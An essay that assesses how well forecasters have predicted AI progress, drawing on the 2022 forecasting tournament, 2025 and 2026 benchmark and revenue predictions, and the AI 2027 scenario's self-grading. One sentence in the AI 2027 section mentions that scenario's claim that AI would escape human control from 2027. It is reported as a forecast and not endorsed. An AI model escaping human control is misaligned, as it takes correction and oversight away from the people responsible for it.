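The cluster remains, but it is much stronger among people who had chosen to work on AGI. AI Impacts (2015) used an edited version of the data and found that, for predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, though these groups had only 13 and 16 members. It also found that dates given in surveys were roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people. People with exciting forecasts are probably more likely to publish them. The old predictions are therefore poor evidence of what the whole field believed, though they are good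 evidence that people who announced a date for AGI tended to choose one too early.

Armstrong and Sotala gave a reason to distrust all predicted dates for AGI, including those from experts. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts AGI in twenty years gets no such feedback.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters get feedback on questions that resolve within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast alone, then in teams, over four months. The institute gave prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. For distant questions, such as those about 2100, it scored people by how well they predicted other forecasters' answers, because the outcomes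 would not be known for decades.

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the median probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists:

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

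Five people are too few to represent AI experts, and the forecasters' other answers raise doubts about how firmly they held these views. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as much as that would. This stricter standard may explain part of the difference. But their answers about economic growth were inconsistent. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, although a later deadline cannot make the same event less likely.

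The tournament closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the scored questions concerned tests of AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

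| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the four results are not independent. Someone who had trusted both groups equally beforehand, and who counted the four as one result of average strength, would now favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Treating the results as independent would mean multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7), which gives about 65 to 1.

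The experts also did no better than the superforecasters across all 38 questions. They overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts may expect more progress in their own fields, which would have made them look skilful in the field that advanced quickly.

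In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their answers helped considerably, but even the median did not beat the program. This is some of the best evidence for preferring trends to judgement. However, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that the program did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Extending a trend works well until something breaks it, and the arrival of AGI might do that.

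Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

Forecasts from a few years earlier were less one-sided. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares events with the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judges the researchers' timing "just right" overall. AI had started writing school essays, for example, but still couldn't fold laundry.

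### Forecasts for 2025

The newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project reviewed the answers of 421 people. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than most AI researchers did.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
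|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
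| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because some people answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The group still did well on benchmarks. Some forecasters who underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking, misjudged the companies as well as the technology, because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores.

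The forecasters overestimated only one benchmark score, on SWE-bench Verified, and that may have been because the test was faulty rather than because they misjudged how quickly AI was learning to program. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions.

The largest miss was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, and Epoch calculates that $6.4 billion would have been more accurate for the end of 2024. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple. It grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

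People who expected AI to fail at particular tasks also had to revise their views. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 2023 forecast by Jessica Taylor that AI would still fail at some word puzzle that was similar to one she had written and easy for people. She later graded it false and said she had underestimated language models.

### The authors' grading of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company month by month until AI takes over the company's research in 2027. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August it had raised its estimate to 70–90%.

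Some of this change may have come from what the group measured. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the AI 2027 team said that the leading company's valuation had been growing at 44% of the predicted speed when the group graded it, but was about on trend a few months later. A private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money, so one funding round can move the average a lot without any change in AI.

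Revenue was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario throughout. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the largest AI company in the scenario earned $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

The scenario describes the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected events to move somewhat more slowly than the scenario, so a pace of 70–90% does not make them overoptimistic by their own standards. But the grades cover only the lead-up to the scenario's boldest claims, about AI automating research and then escaping human control, which concern events from 2027 onwards.

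### Forecasts for 2026

Experts outside this circle expected much less progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the institute's median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

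A single result on this test is weak support for that conclusion. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The best score therefore rose from 7% to 33% with only four more solutions, at least two of them to problems that none of the earlier models had solved. The appearance of the same error in the institute's 2022 tournament is stronger evidence.

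In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads and himself. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Most members of the institute's panel had expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but Todd says AI systems passed three hours in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July.

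AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate it fully. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

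Todd chose which forecasts to compare and graded his own, counting three of his formal forecasts as inside his stated ranges and two as much too slow. He had also argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the conclusion that others were too cautious suits his position. But most of the forecasts he cites are numbers that people gave the institute in advance, so he had little room to grade them generously.

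His account of his errors is useful for anyone who extends trends. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as small, although on a logarithmic scale it equals a rise from 10% to 20%.

### Forecasts that came too early

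Company heads have made forecasts that were too optimistic. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which it wasn't. Todd considers the heads of AI companies only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months he covers. He suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. If the same correction applied to their AGI forecasts, the range of one to four years would become one to 12 years. That is a large extrapolation, because Todd's rule comes from near-term claims, which are easier to make when a company already knows what its next model can do.

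Between August 2025 and July 2026, a year of rapid progress, the median Metaculus forecast for the first "weakly general" AI moved later, to August 2028. Hadshar records that in October 2022 the median was 2028 for this weak standard and 2040 for the strong one. By July 2026, the weak date was back at 2028, while the strong date had moved about eight years earlier, to 2032.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* gives one reason why expectations cooled during 2025. Training models to reason had made them much better at mathematics and programming, but it did not suddenly enable them to book a flight or organise an event. Some people had expected the improvement to carry over to ordinary tasks like these, as had happened when companies trained models to follow instructions. The Metaculus date may also have moved later, since the question can stay open merely because nobody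 has run all the tests on its list.

The forecasts that were too optimistic and those that were too slow were about different things, so their errors don't cancel out. Forecasters mostly underestimated scores and revenue, while the overly optimistic predictions were usually about broad abilities or effects on society. Todd and most of the forecasters he compares were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026.

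### What accuracy a year ahead can show

A year of results tests a forecaster's belief about how quickly scores will rise, but not her belief about what score would amount to AGI. Suppose the best system scores 160 on some index today and 175 a year later:

| Forecaster | Expected yearly gain | Score she thinks AGI needs | Her forecast today | Error after a year | Her forecast then, at 15 points a year |
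|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 points | 205 | 3 years | None | 2 years |
| Beth | 15 points | 460 | 20 years | None | 19 years |
| Carla | 5 points | 205 | 9 years | 10 points too low | 2 years |

Carla was wrong about pace and has good reason to move her forecast date much earlier. Ana and Beth were both exactly right about pace, but their forecast dates still differ by 17 years.

Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, differ by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI attributes much of this gap to how they interpret benchmarks, since Lifland thinks rising scores are a better guide to progress towards AGI than Erdil does. In Epoch's review, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later made almost equally accurate forecasts for 2025. Similarly, participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no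 correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

Someone could forecast benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about what the benchmarks measure. RE-Bench, for example, contains separate machine learning problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A forecaster who took human-level scores on RE-Bench to mean that AI could automate research would have been wrong at the end of 2025, even if she had predicted the score of 1.13 exactly.

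Evidence from outside the benchmarks is more useful here. Revenue has grown rapidly, which counts against Beth's view because customers are paying for work they find useful. There has been no large effect on employment, but this is weaker evidence against Ana's view, since companies may take years to reorganise around a capable system.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes only more work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but not insight. Benchmark scores since 2024 have risen steadily enough to resemble grind. Forecasters who extended those trends have earned some trust about the date of AGI if the remaining steps are similar, but their accuracy so far gives them no special advantage if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, as Deutsch believes.

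The 2022 tournament's AGI question for 2030 will provide a more direct test, but probably not a decisive one. AI experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by then, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have done only slightly better, having given that outcome 99% against the experts' 91%.
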